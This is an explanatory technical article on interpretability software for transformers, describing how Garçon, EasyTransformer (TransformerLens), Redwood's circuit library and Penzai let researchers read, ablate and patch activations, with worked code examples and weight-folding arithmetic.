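# Interpretability libraries for transformers: Garçon, EasyTransformer, Redwood's Rust circuit library and Penzai

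## What an interpretability library has to do

Interpretability libraries are software for reading and changing the internal values of a neural network while it runs. Garçon, EasyTransformer, Redwood Research's Rust circuit library and Penzai appeared between 2021 and 2024. All four support research on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, and mostly research in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines that field as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms a person can understand, and compares it to recovering source code from a compiled program.

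A researcher who wants to know how a language model turns its input into its output needs to see the numbers it computes in between. The researcher also needs to change some of those numbers and observe the result, because a number can accompany a behavior without causing it.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, normally of about 50,000 entries. The model then computes a set of output scores from these tokens in one forward pass. Each array of numbers it computes along the way is called an activation.

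The model begins by looking up a vector for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this vector has 768 entries. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately.

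An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three short vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle how much information moves from one position to another, and values settle what moves. For a destination position i and a source position j, with d the length of the query and key vectors, the head computes:

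```
score[i, j]   = (query[i] · key[j]) / √d          for j ≤ i
pattern[i, :] = softmax(score[i, :])
z[i]          = sum over j of pattern[i, j] × value[j]
output[i]     = z[i] × W_O
```

The softmax turns a row of scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that add up to 1. In GPT-2 and similar models j never exceeds i, so information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. W_O is a learned matrix that maps the short vector z back to the width of the residual stream. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads.

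The MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. Each entry of the intermediate vector is a neuron, which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Only the division is non-linear, so EasyTransformer can absorb the scale and shift into the weights of the next layer. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next.

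### Reading, ablating and patching one head

In a tutorial on the forum LessWrong from the winter of 2022–23, StefanHex uses the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which a competent model continues with "Hart". In a small two-layer model, head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero) contributes much of the computation behind this prediction.

The simplest operation is to read an activation. The researcher runs the prompt, saves the attention pattern of head 1.6 and looks at the row for the final token. The head attends to the position of "Hart", so it may be copying the surname to the final position. The pattern alone cannot confirm this, because a head can attend to a token without moving any useful information from it.

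The researcher runs the prompt again and sets the head's output to zero before it reaches the residual stream. If the logit for "Hart" drops, the head contributed to the prediction. An intervention is any deliberate change to an activation or component during a forward pass, and an ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Instead of zero, the replacement can be an average over many inputs or a value from a different input. The choice affects how to interpret the result. Zero may be far from anything the head normally outputs, so the logit may drop because later layers receive an unusual input, not because they lose the surname. StefanHex rarely ablates with zeros or averages because they "can mess up your model and produce weird results".

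Activation patching avoids much of this problem. It replaces an activation from one input with the same activation from another. Here the second prompt could name Alex Carroll, with the same number of tokens so that positions line up. In GPT-2, StefanHex took the residual stream at the surname's position after layer 6 from the Carroll run and put it into the Hart run. The model's answer changed to "Carroll", which means this one vector carried the surname. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the information is. In GPT-2, the surname moves to the final token mostly around layer 10.

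The same method works for single heads. In the two-layer model, patching the output of head 1.6 had the largest effect, with smaller effects from heads 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1. From these results and the attention patterns, StefanHex inferred that head 0.2 writes information about "Alex" into the position of "Hart", and that at the second "Alex", head 1.6 attends to the position after the first "Alex" and copies the surname from it. Researchers call such a pair of heads an induction circuit. StefanHex was fairly sure of this circuit, but also suspected a second variant involving head 0.1 and had not yet tested it.

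A library also has to compute gradients at internal activations. The researcher picks one number, such as the logit of "Hart" minus the logit of "Carroll", and backpropagates from it. The gradient at an activation shows how much that number would change if each entry of the activation changed slightly. The dot product of this gradient with the difference between the Hart and Carroll activations estimates the effect of a patch. One backward pass gives these estimates for the whole network, while actual patching needs a separate forward pass for each patch. The estimates are first-order, so they can be badly off for large changes.

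### Why ordinary model code gets in the way

None of these operations is mathematically difficult, but Johnson (2024) points out in *Penzai + Treescope* that most model code is built for efficient training and inference. Fast code often never creates the arrays a researcher wants.

The attention pattern is the clearest case of an intermediate value that fast code never stores in full. For N tokens it has N² entries per head, so 8,000 tokens give 64 million entries, and moving them in and out of a graphics chip's main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The algorithm in *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids moving them. It loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into fast on-chip memory, computes their share of the scores, and updates a running maximum, a running sum and a partial output for each row. Programmers call this fusing the operations. The final output is exact, and the extra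 memory needed grows only in proportion to N. But because the full pattern never exists in memory, an interpretability library can't read or replace it.

Fused attention is also the default. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes FlashAttention as the default across modern language-model software. Hugging Face is the company whose model code most open research runs on, and its library defaults to a PyTorch function that picks the fastest available implementation, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. The function's reference page, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, lists a single return value, the attention output.

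Hugging Face's library also has slower, unfused code, which it calls "eager". A model can optionally return its hidden states and attention patterns, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documents. This is enough for reading activations but not for intervening on them, because by the time the model returns an attention pattern, the layer has already multiplied it by the values, so editing the returned copy has no effect on the model's output.

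Standard code doesn't compute each head's output separately either. It joins the z vectors of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which gives the sum of the head outputs directly. GPT-2 also packs the query, key and value weights into a single matrix, which Nanda calls "horrifying".

An interpretability library also has to handle differences in how models name their layers and format their outputs. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h`, while those of Meta's LLaMA are under `model.model.layers`. Output formats can also change between versions. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, Qwen and Llama layers return a bare array instead of a tuple, a Python container with the array as its first element. Analysis code that takes the first element now gets the activation for only the first prompt in the batch. Python raises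 no error at that step, and Dumas reports silent bugs in many experiments.

### PyTorch hooks

PyTorch, the framework in which most open models are written, lets users read and change a model's internals through hooks. A PyTorch model consists of nested objects called modules, and a hook is a function that a user can attach to any of them. When a program calls a module, PyTorch runs any pre-forward hooks on the inputs, then the module's own computation, then any forward hooks on the outputs. If a hook returns a value, that value replaces the input or output; otherwise the run continues unchanged. Backward hooks do the same for gradients.

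This is enough to zero one head in GPT-2:

```python
def zero_head(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()            # 12 heads × 64 entries, end to end
    z[:, :, 3*64 : 4*64] = 0       # head 3
    return (z,)

out_proj = model.transformer.h[10].attn.c_proj
handle = out_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_head)
logits = model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The code is short, but writing it requires knowing that the output matrix is named `c_proj` in GPT-2, that the heads' outputs are concatenated in blocks of 64, and that the code has to act just before that matrix is applied. The same code won't work on LLaMA, whose modules have different names.

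A more basic limit is that hooks fire only where a module begins or ends. LLaMA's eager code stores the attention pattern in a temporary variable in the middle of a module's computation, so no module hook can reach it there. GPT-2's eager code passes the pattern through a separate module for dropout (a training technique that sets random entries to zero), so a hook on that module can read or replace it. Whether a hook can reach the pattern depends on how each model's programmers divided the code into modules.

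Hooks also stay in place until someone removes them. A researcher who forgets the last line above will run every later experiment with head 3 missing, and StefanHex warns readers to reset hooks each time. PyTorch also offers a hook that applies to all modules at once, but it is intended only for debugging and profiling because it adds global state (*torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*). PyTorch can compile a model into faster code, but by default, adding or removing hooks afterwards does not change the compiled program. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) describes a setting that turns the check for hook changes back on, which slows the program somewhat.

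Finally, a library has to handle models too large for one machine. Hooks work well when the model runs in a notebook on a single machine, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Garcon*, found no obvious way to extend that workflow to a model spread across several machines. Anthropic built Garçon to solve this problem, using named probe points on a remote server.

### Reimplementation and wrapper

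Libraries address these problems in two general ways. In a reimplementation, the library loads the original model's trained weights into new model code written for analysis. This code can compute attention in plain steps, include a hook point (a named place where a hook can attach) after each step, and use the same names for every model. A wrapper keeps the original code and adds access to the model's internals.

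Dumas describes a trade-off between reimplementing models and wrapping their original code. A reimplementation needs handwritten support for each new architecture, and the result can differ slightly from the original. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports such differences for Mixtral, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sublayers. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts are chosen, and in half precision the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. A wrapper keeps the original behavior because it runs the original code, but it also inherits that code's names and any changes between versions. Dumas's library, nnterp, tries to combine the benefits of both approaches by building on NNsight, an existing wrapper, and giving the parts of Hugging Face models consistent names.

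When nnterp exposes attention patterns, the wrapped model's outputs are not always numerically identical to those of the model as people normally run it. The library must switch the model to eager attention to expose the patterns, and PyTorch's developers caution that outputs can vary with the attention implementation. Access to the patterns also depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release can break it.

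EasyTransformer and Penzai are both reimplementations. Penzai loads the weights of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models into its own transformer, but its users edit the model as a data structure instead of attaching hooks. Redwood's library re-expresses the network as a graph of mathematical operations. This has the main drawback of reimplementing, since someone must restate the model in the library's terms, but it produces an expression that users can rewrite rather than ordinary model code.

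Garçon fits the distinction between copying and wrapping least well. It instruments Anthropic's own model code, and Elhage and colleagues describe their implementation as "very tied to the particular details of our model code". It is a reimplementation only in a loose sense, because Anthropic had no outside original to copy. Choosing between copying and wrapping is mainly a problem for people who study models whose code they do not control, since a laboratory that owns the code can decide where the access points go.

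### The systems by date

- **December 2021: Garçon.** Anthropic described it on 22 December, alongside *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a study of the algorithms inside small transformers.
- **2022: EasyTransformer.** Its maker was Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Garçon note. By early 2023 it had its present name, TransformerLens.
- **2022–2023: the Rust circuit library.** Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, built it for its own interpretability work.
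- **2024: Penzai.** Daniel D. Johnson of Google DeepMind presented it in a paper that August.
- **April 2026: TransformerLens 3.0.** Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a wrapper around Hugging Face's models as the new main path. The original reimplementation still works, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* marks it as deprecated, with removal due in the next major version.

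## Garçon: named probe points on a remote model server

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (learned weights). At two bytes each, they take up 350 GB. The largest graphics chips (GPUs) of 2021 had 80 GB of memory, so GPT-3 needs at least five of them, and a server with eight 40 GB GPUs can't hold it. Engineers have to split a model of this size across GPUs. They can put different layers on different GPUs, divide the matrices inside each layer, or do both. Each GPU then has its own process to run its part.

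PyTorch hooks don't fit this arrangement well. A hook attaches to a module in the memory of one process, and a notebook is one process on one machine. If layer 80 runs on another machine, the notebook has no module to hook. Elhage and colleagues wanted to examine and ablate components of the largest models Anthropic trained, so they moved the model out of the notebook and onto a server. The notebook sends the server the same requests whether the model occupies one GPU or several machines.

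### A session with Garçon

A researcher starts a server from the command line:

```
python -m garcon.launch --snapshot PATH-TO-MODEL --name my-garcon
```

A snapshot is a saved copy of a model in Anthropic's storage. The researcher supplies only its path and a name for the server, because Garçon detects the model's configuration and the number of GPUs by itself. The next step is to connect from a notebook or a script:

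```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")
tokens = rmodel.encode("Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex")
logits = rmodel.forward(tokens)
```

The "r" in `rmodel` stands for "remote". By default, `forward` runs one forward pass and returns the logits for every token. Researchers can also start a server from inside the notebook with `garcon.launch_and_connect`. Garçon then names the server after the model's path, so running the same cell again reconnects to the existing server. A server started this way shuts down after an hour without use, so a forgotten experiment doesn't tie up GPUs for long.

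Users access the model's internals through probe points, Garçon's name for hook points. For example, `layers.4.mlp.pre_activation` and `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` refer to the arrays just before and just after the non-linear function in layer 4's MLP. Because Anthropic's engineers controlled the model code, they could also put probe points in the middle of a module's computation. The set of probe points can vary with a model's architecture and size.

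The researcher's function, called a probe function, takes two arguments. The first is a "save context", an object on the server where the function can store data for later. The second is the tensor (array) at that point in the model. If the function returns a tensor, it replaces the original, as with PyTorch's hooks.

This code reads the activations of all neurons in one MLP layer:

```python
def save_acts(save_ctx, acts):
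    save_ctx.acts = acts

place = 'layers.4.mlp.post_activation'
probe = rmodel.probe_points[place].probe(save_acts)

rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[probe])
acts = rmodel.recordings()[place].acts
```

The forward pass stores the activations in the save context on the server. `recordings()` then fetches the saved data as a dictionary keyed by probe point name.

To ablate a neuron, the probe function changes the tensor and returns it:

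```python
def ablate_neuron(layer, mlp_idx):
    def zero_out(save_ctx, tensor):
        tensor[:, :, mlp_idx] = 0
        return tensor
    place = rmodel.probe_points[f'layers.{layer}.mlp.pre_activation']
    return place.probe(zero_out)

probe = ablate_neuron(4, 123)
logits = rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[probe])
```

The tensor's three dimensions are the input text, the token position and the neuron, so this sets neuron 123 to zero at every position. The snippet published by Elhage and colleagues has two errors. Its last line lacks a closing square bracket, which causes an immediate syntax error. The inner function also uses a variable called `unit`, although the argument is named `mlp_idx`. This normally makes the function fail when it runs, but if an earlier notebook cell had defined `unit`, the function would use that value and silently zero the wrong neuron.

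The ablation acts before the non-linear function. Zero is still the right value there for common functions such as ReLU and GELU, which map zero to zero. Elhage and colleagues add that in practice they might use an average activation instead. The choice of probe point then matters, because applying the function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging the function's outputs. To give the next matrix the neuron's average output, the researcher has to use `post_activation`.

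Activation patching requires no additional features. The researcher records a tensor during the run on "Alex Carroll" and then runs the "Alex Hart" prompt with a probe function that returns the recorded tensor. Garçon can also run backward passes if the researcher supplies the number to differentiate.

Garçon attaches probes to a single call of `forward`, so an ablation doesn't carry over into later runs the way a forgotten PyTorch hook does.

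The server also gives access to the weights, under names similar to those of the probe points:

```python
W = rmodel.get_parameter('layers.4.mlp.up_proj')
```

This is purely a convenience, since Anthropic's researchers could also download the weights from storage.

### How the server works

The server runs one process per GPU. The first process, "rank 0", listens on a network socket for requests. It broadcasts each request to the other processes, and every process executes it at the same time. If a request needs data from several GPUs, a gather operation collects the data at rank 0, which sends it to the notebook.

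Every process has to take part even when the researcher only wants something from layer 4. A GPU that holds part of a matrix can compute only part of the product, so the processes have to combine their parts before the model can continue. If one of them skipped the request, the rest would wait for it indefinitely. Garçon hides this from the researcher, who refers to a probe point by name without knowing which machine it is on.

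Garçon also has to get functions from the notebook to the server. Python's standard tool for turning objects into bytes, pickle, stores only a function's name and the name of the file that defines it, so the receiving program needs its own copy of that file. The server has no such copy for a function that a researcher just typed into a notebook. Garçon therefore uses the cloudpickle package, which includes the function's compiled code and the values it depends on. For `ablate_neuron(4, 123)`, this means the inner function and the number 123. Researchers can then write a new measurement and run it on a model spread across several machines without changing the server.

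Pickling large arrays is slow, so Garçon sends them more directly. Elhage and colleagues put flexibility ahead of speed, but their experiments often involved tens of gigabytes of data, and handling that much carelessly would have ruled some experiments out.

Garçon is about 1,000 lines of code, but building it from scratch would take more work than that suggests, because it relies heavily on code Anthropic already had for running models on many GPUs.

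### Why researchers send functions

Elhage and colleagues admit the interface is "flexible but somewhat unwieldy". To look at a single activation, a researcher has to create a probe, run the model and fetch the recording. It would be simpler if the server saved every activation and let the researcher choose afterwards.

They decided against this because they wanted the server to capture only what a researcher asks for, to shrink data before sending it, and to keep results from one forward pass to the next. The sizes involved show how much each of these is worth. A model of GPT-3's shape has 96 layers, with 96 attention heads and 49,152 MLP neurons in each. For one context (a single input text) of 2,048 tokens, at two bytes per value, the sizes are:

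| Data recorded for one context | Number of values | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All attention patterns | 96 × 96 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 77 GB |
| All MLP activations | 96 × 2,048 × 49,152 | 19 GB |
| All MLP activations at one token position | 96 × 49,152 | 9.4 MB |
| One norm per MLP layer and token | 96 × 2,048 | 0.4 MB |
| One neuron at all token positions | 2,048 | 4 KB |

Saving all the attention patterns and the MLP activations, before and after the non-linear function, takes about 116 GB for one context. Eight GPUs with 80 GB each have 290 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for two such contexts but not three. For a ten-token prompt, all the MLP activations of the same model fit into 94 MB, so a researcher could save them all and decide later which to look at. Capturing data only on request therefore matters mostly for long texts and large batches.

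Shrinking the data on the server makes an even larger difference. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly each MLP layer responds to each token. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations, summarizes 49,152 numbers as one:

```python
def save_norm(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.norm = tensor.norm(dim=-1)
```

This function reduces 19 GB of activations to 0.4 MB of norms when it is attached to all 96 layers. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, the full activations take about 15 seconds to transfer and the norms take less than a millisecond.

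A server that offered a fixed menu of summaries, such as norms, averages and selected positions, could have achieved the same saving without researchers sending it any code. But someone would have had to extend the server each time a researcher thought of a new summary, which happens all the time in exploratory research.

### Finding the top ten examples for every neuron

Keeping data on the server between runs is most useful when an experiment covers a large body of text. A common way to guess what a neuron responds to is to find the tokens that activate it most. Elhage and colleagues did this by running up to millions of training examples through a model and keeping the top ten activations for each neuron.

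Suppose a neuron's ten highest activations so far range from 9.1 down to 4.2. The next text activates it at 5.0 on one token and at 3.8 or less on all others. The 5.0 replaces the 4.2 in the list. The server can discard the text's other activations because ten higher values already exist and no later text can remove them. The list is therefore always exact for the texts processed so far.

A probe function can do this for a whole layer at once:

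```python
def keep_top10(save_ctx, tensor):
    acts = tensor.flatten(0, 1)               # tokens × neurons
    seen = getattr(save_ctx, 'seen', 0)       # tokens in earlier runs
    top, where = acts.topk(10, dim=0)         # this run's ten highest
    where = where + seen
    if seen > 0:
        top = torch.cat([save_ctx.top, top])  # old ten and new ten
        where = torch.cat([save_ctx.where, where])
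        top, rows = top.topk(10, dim=0)
        where = where.gather(0, rows)
    save_ctx.top, save_ctx.where = top, where
    save_ctx.seen = seen + len(acts)
```

For each neuron, the function finds the ten highest activations in the new text, merges them with the ten from earlier texts and keeps the ten highest. It also records which token each value came from, so the researcher can look up the text later. It returns nothing, so the model runs as usual.

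The model has about 4.7 million neurons. With two bytes for each activation and eight for the token's number, the lists take up 0.47 GB in total, however much text the model processes. Storing the full activations for a million contexts of 2,048 tokens would take 19 million GB.

Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning full activations for every example would make this kind of computation "orders of magnitude slower". A rough calculation for GPT-3's shape gives a smaller factor, about 20. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, or 7 × 10¹⁴ operations for one context. Eight GPUs of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, so the pass takes around 0.7 seconds. Sending the activations over the same 10-gigabit connection takes 15 seconds. For a million contexts, the transfer would increase the total time from about eight days to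 six months.

The slowdown is larger for smaller models, because the data per layer grows in proportion to the model's width, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. A model an eighth as wide would be around 170 times slower with full transfers, if the GPUs ran equally efficiently. So Elhage and colleagues' estimate is about right for mid-sized models and somewhat high for the largest, at least on a network of this speed.

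Saved data stays on the server between runs, so a researcher who runs `keep_top10` on one set of texts and then on another over the same connection, without clearing the save context, gets a list that mixes the two. Garçon keeps a separate save context for each connection, so several people can share a server without mixing up their recordings.

### easy_garcon and use inside Anthropic

For the many experiments that don't need any of this, Anthropic had easy_garcon, a wrapper with a simpler, less powerful interface for looking at a model's activations on one context. Elhage and colleagues compare the probe interface to assembly language, a low-level language on which programmers build more convenient ones. They expected to add more wrappers as they learned which patterns came up often.

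By December 2021 Anthropic's interpretability team used Garçon for "essentially all" of its work, and other teams at the company used it occasionally for exploration. The only evidence for this is the developers' own account, which gives no usage figures. The account is plausible, though, because Garçon was useful even for models that fit in a notebook. Researchers could use the same commands for every model and no longer had to wait for one to load.

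Elhage and colleagues measure this wait as the "time to first plot", a term from the Julia programming language community for the time between starting work and seeing a first graph. People who train large models tend to ignore such delays because training takes so long, but someone exploring a model faces the delay before trying each new idea. Reading 350 GB from storage at 2 GB per second takes about three minutes. Anthropic kept its most commonly used models loaded on running servers, so researchers could connect and begin at once. Restarting the notebook doesn't unload the model, because the model runs in a separate process.

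Anthropic has since mentioned Garçon mainly in job advertisements. The advertisement for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* that was online in April 2024 lists it as a representative project and describes it as a way to reach a model's internals from a Jupyter notebook. Anthropic still used almost the same description in January 2026. A version from April 2026 also mentions a "customized inference stack" for interpretability, with services that can edit activations during a forward pass, for example by adding a steering vector. This is a fixed vector that pushes the model's behavior in some direction, and a probe function in Garçon's interface can add one by returning `tensor + vector`. It is unclear from the advertisements whether any of the 2021 code is still in use, but Anthropic clearly still needs the kind of access Garçon was built to provide.

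Both versions from 2026 also mention a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations. Anthropic's team trains dictionary learning models, which break activations down into more interpretable parts. These models learn from the activation vectors themselves, so reducing the activations to a norm or a list of top examples on the server would discard data they need.

### Limits

Anthropic never released Garçon. Elhage and colleagues considered the general approach more valuable than the details of their code, and they offered to talk to other laboratories that wanted to build something similar. The code would have had limited use elsewhere because it depended on Anthropic's own models and infrastructure. In May 2025 Anthropic did release a library for tracing circuits in models whose weights anyone can download, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed through its fellowship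 program. The library produces attribution graphs, which diagram the internal steps behind a particular output. Unlike Garçon, it is not a general server for running experiments on large models.

The interface also requires trust in its users, because a Garçon server runs any Python code they send with the server's own permissions. A malicious user could read files or copy the model, and a careless one could block the server for everyone with an endless loop. This was a reasonable choice for a small company in 2021, because the researchers could already download the weights and Garçon gave them little extra access. A public service can't rely on its users already having that access, and NDIF, which runs experiments on shared models for outside researchers, was designed to accept graphs of operations instead of arbitrary Python code.

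Even inside a company, the risk grows with the number of employees and the value of the models. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes a new effort to make researchers' deep access to its frontier models "secure by default". One project is a hardened environment for experiments directly on these models' weights. The advertisement doesn't mention Garçon, but the project addresses the same problem of letting researchers experiment freely without giving them unrestricted control of the machine.

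Outside the large laboratories, working with models spread over several GPUs remained difficult. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that reads and steers activations during normal text generation, on Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. It says earlier methods assume a single device or offline analysis. Anthropic's researchers were already changing activations in models across several machines in 2021, so the paper's claim that such work on large models had been "effectively not possible" is too strong, though it is closer to the truth for people who had only public tools.

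When Nanda left Anthropic to do independent research, he no longer had Garçon and found little public software for studying a model's internals, so he wrote EasyTransformer. In the TransformerLens documentation, he describes EasyTransformer's core features as "heavily inspired" by Garçon.

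## EasyTransformer: one rewritten transformer for many pretrained models

EasyTransformer gave people outside Anthropic much of what Garçon offered the company's own researchers, though only for models small enough to run in a notebook. The library was later renamed TransformerLens, and in its package description Nanda credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garçon and showing him the value of good infrastructure for exploratory research. Nanda wanted the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result to be as small as possible. Garçon had narrowed that gap by keeping large models loaded on servers. Nanda thought many important open problems needed only a small model, so his library didn't need servers.

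Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Nanda's repository to 26 August 2022. On 1 November, Nanda mentioned in *Real-Time Research Recording* that he was still writing the EasyTransformer library. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), published that month, was the first large study to use it. Its five authors, who worked at Redwood Research, thank Nanda for feedback.

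Their code is in Redwood's Easy-Transformer repository, which is a fork of Nanda's library, a separate copy that GitHub links to the original. The shared name makes it easy to mistake the library for Redwood's work. The fork's readme, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, calls it a "one-time code drop" and recommends TransformerLens to anyone who wants to do this kind of research. On 7 November, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda still wrote of "my EasyTransformer library" and listed the paper's codebase separately. In an interview Daniel Filan published on 4 February 2023, Nanda called the library TransformerLens. Some old code stopped working after the renaming, so he kept the earlier version under the tag "v1".

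### One class for every model

The library loads every model as an instance of the same Python class, called HookedTransformer since the renaming. A configuration specifies the number of layers and heads, the width of the residual stream, the kind of normalization and how the model represents token positions. The class builds a transformer from this configuration, and a conversion function then loads the trained weights into it.

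Each model family needs its own conversion function, because each stores its weights differently. GPT-2's function has to split the packed matrix of query, key and value weights and then separate the heads. For the queries, this amounts to:

```python
W = gpt2.transformer.h[0].attn.c_attn.weight      # 768 × 2,304
W_Q, W_K, W_V = W.tensor_split(3, dim=1)          # 768 × 768 each
W_Q = W_Q.reshape(768, 12, 64).permute(1, 0, 2)   # 12 × 768 × 64
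```

The first dimension of the result indexes the head, so `W_Q[3]` is the query matrix of head 3. The conversion also arranges the key, value and output weights by head, so an experiment no longer depends on how the original programmers packed them.

The class also solves the problem that PyTorch hooks fire only where a module begins or ends. Nanda put a small module, called a HookPoint, around every intermediate value that a researcher might want. Its computation does nothing:

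```python
class HookPoint(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return x
```

The attention code passes its pattern through one of these modules before multiplying it by the values. A hook on the module can read or replace the pattern, and any replacement affects the rest of the run.

By default, GPT-2 small has 17 hook points in each of its 12 layers and four outside them, or 208 in total. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* includes a full list with shapes. These are some of them for one prompt of ten tokens:

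| Value | Hook point in layer 0 | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| Queries of all heads | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention patterns | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 |
| Weighted sums of values (z) | `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Neurons after the non-linear function | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_post` | 1 × 10 × 3,072 |

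Hook points have the same names in every model. In the demo, Nanda looks for induction heads by running GPT-2 small on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. In the second half, an induction head attends 49 tokens back, to the token after the current token's first occurrence. The hook averages each head's attention at that distance, and a filter attaches it to every hook point whose name ends in "pattern". Head 5.5 scores extremely high. Nanda then runs the same analysis on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, after changing little more than the model's name.

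Supporting many model families in one class makes the code hard to read. For example, it has separate branches for each kind of normalization, and Nanda calls it "a bit of a mess" because of all the flags for different model families. He advises people who want to understand the code to start with a separate, minimal implementation of GPT-2 that uses the same names. Garçon could already split a model across several GPUs, but early versions of TransformerLens couldn't, which ruled out most models above about 7 billion parameters.

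### Reading, ablating and patching

The following code reads the attention pattern of head 10.3 in GPT-2 small and then ablates the head:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens("Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex")

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.10.attn.hook_pattern"][0, 3]

def zero_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
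    return z

ablated_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.10.attn.hook_z", zero_head)])
```

This code works on any supported model that has a head 10.3 because, unlike the version with plain PyTorch hooks, it doesn't depend on GPT-2's module names or on how GPT-2 packs its heads.

`run_with_cache` saves every activation by default and lets the researcher choose among them afterwards. Elhage and his co-authors had rejected that design for Garçon because of the amount of data. For GPT-2 small, the amount is usually manageable. In single precision, all 208 activations take up about 7 MB for a ten-token prompt and 1.9 GB for a 1,024-token prompt, the longest the model accepts. Attention scores and patterns make up more than half of the 1.9 GB. For long calculations over many texts, Nanda recommends a hook that keeps only a summary, as Garçon's users did.

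`run_with_hooks` attaches the hooks to the model, runs it and then removes them. In the version Nanda describes in the demo, a hook that crashes can prevent this cleanup, and later experiments run with the leftover hooks until the researcher calls `model.reset_hooks()`.

The demo also shows activation patching. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store, and the text stops after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk. The logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is 4.276 for the clean prompt and −2.738 for the corrupted one. Nanda runs the corrupted prompt once for each layer and position, each time replacing one residual stream vector with its clean counterpart, and computes

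```
(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Patching each of the 17 positions at each of the 12 layers takes 204 forward passes. In the early layers, only the vector at the third name (the giver of the milk) matters, because no other token differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token.

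### Folding and centering the weights

The library also rewrites the weights when it loads a model. The aim is to simplify layer normalization. Suppose the residual stream at some position has two entries, 7 and 3. Subtracting their mean gives (2, −2), and dividing by the standard deviation gives x̂ = (1, −1). Layer normalization then multiplies x̂ by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, and the next layer multiplies the result by its weights W and adds its bias b. These last steps can be combined:

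```
W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b  =  (W diag γ) x̂ + (Wβ + b)
```

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag γ is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. For example, if x̂ = (1, −1), γ = (2, 0.5), β = (1, 0), W = (3, 4) and b = 5, then scaling and shifting x̂ on the left gives (3, −0.5), and the result is 3 × 3 + 4 × (−0.5) + 5 = 12. On the right, the new weights are (3 × 2, 4 × 0.5) = (6, 2) and the new bias is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 5 = 8, so the result is again 6 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 8 = 12.

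Nanda explains the derivation in TransformerLens' *further comments*, writing the matrices on the right-hand side of each product, as the library's code does. He argues that it never makes sense to treat γ and W as separate objects. In the example, the entries of x̂ always add up to zero, so the folded weights (6, 2) make the neuron more active when the first entry of the residual stream is larger than the second. Someone who read W = (3, 4) without γ would conclude the opposite.

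Because the entries of x̂ add up to zero, adding the same number to every weight that multiplies it doesn't change the product. The library therefore subtracts the mean from the folded weights, which turns (6, 2) into (2, −2). The product with x̂ is still 4 and the final result is still 12. Nanda calls this centering the reading weights.

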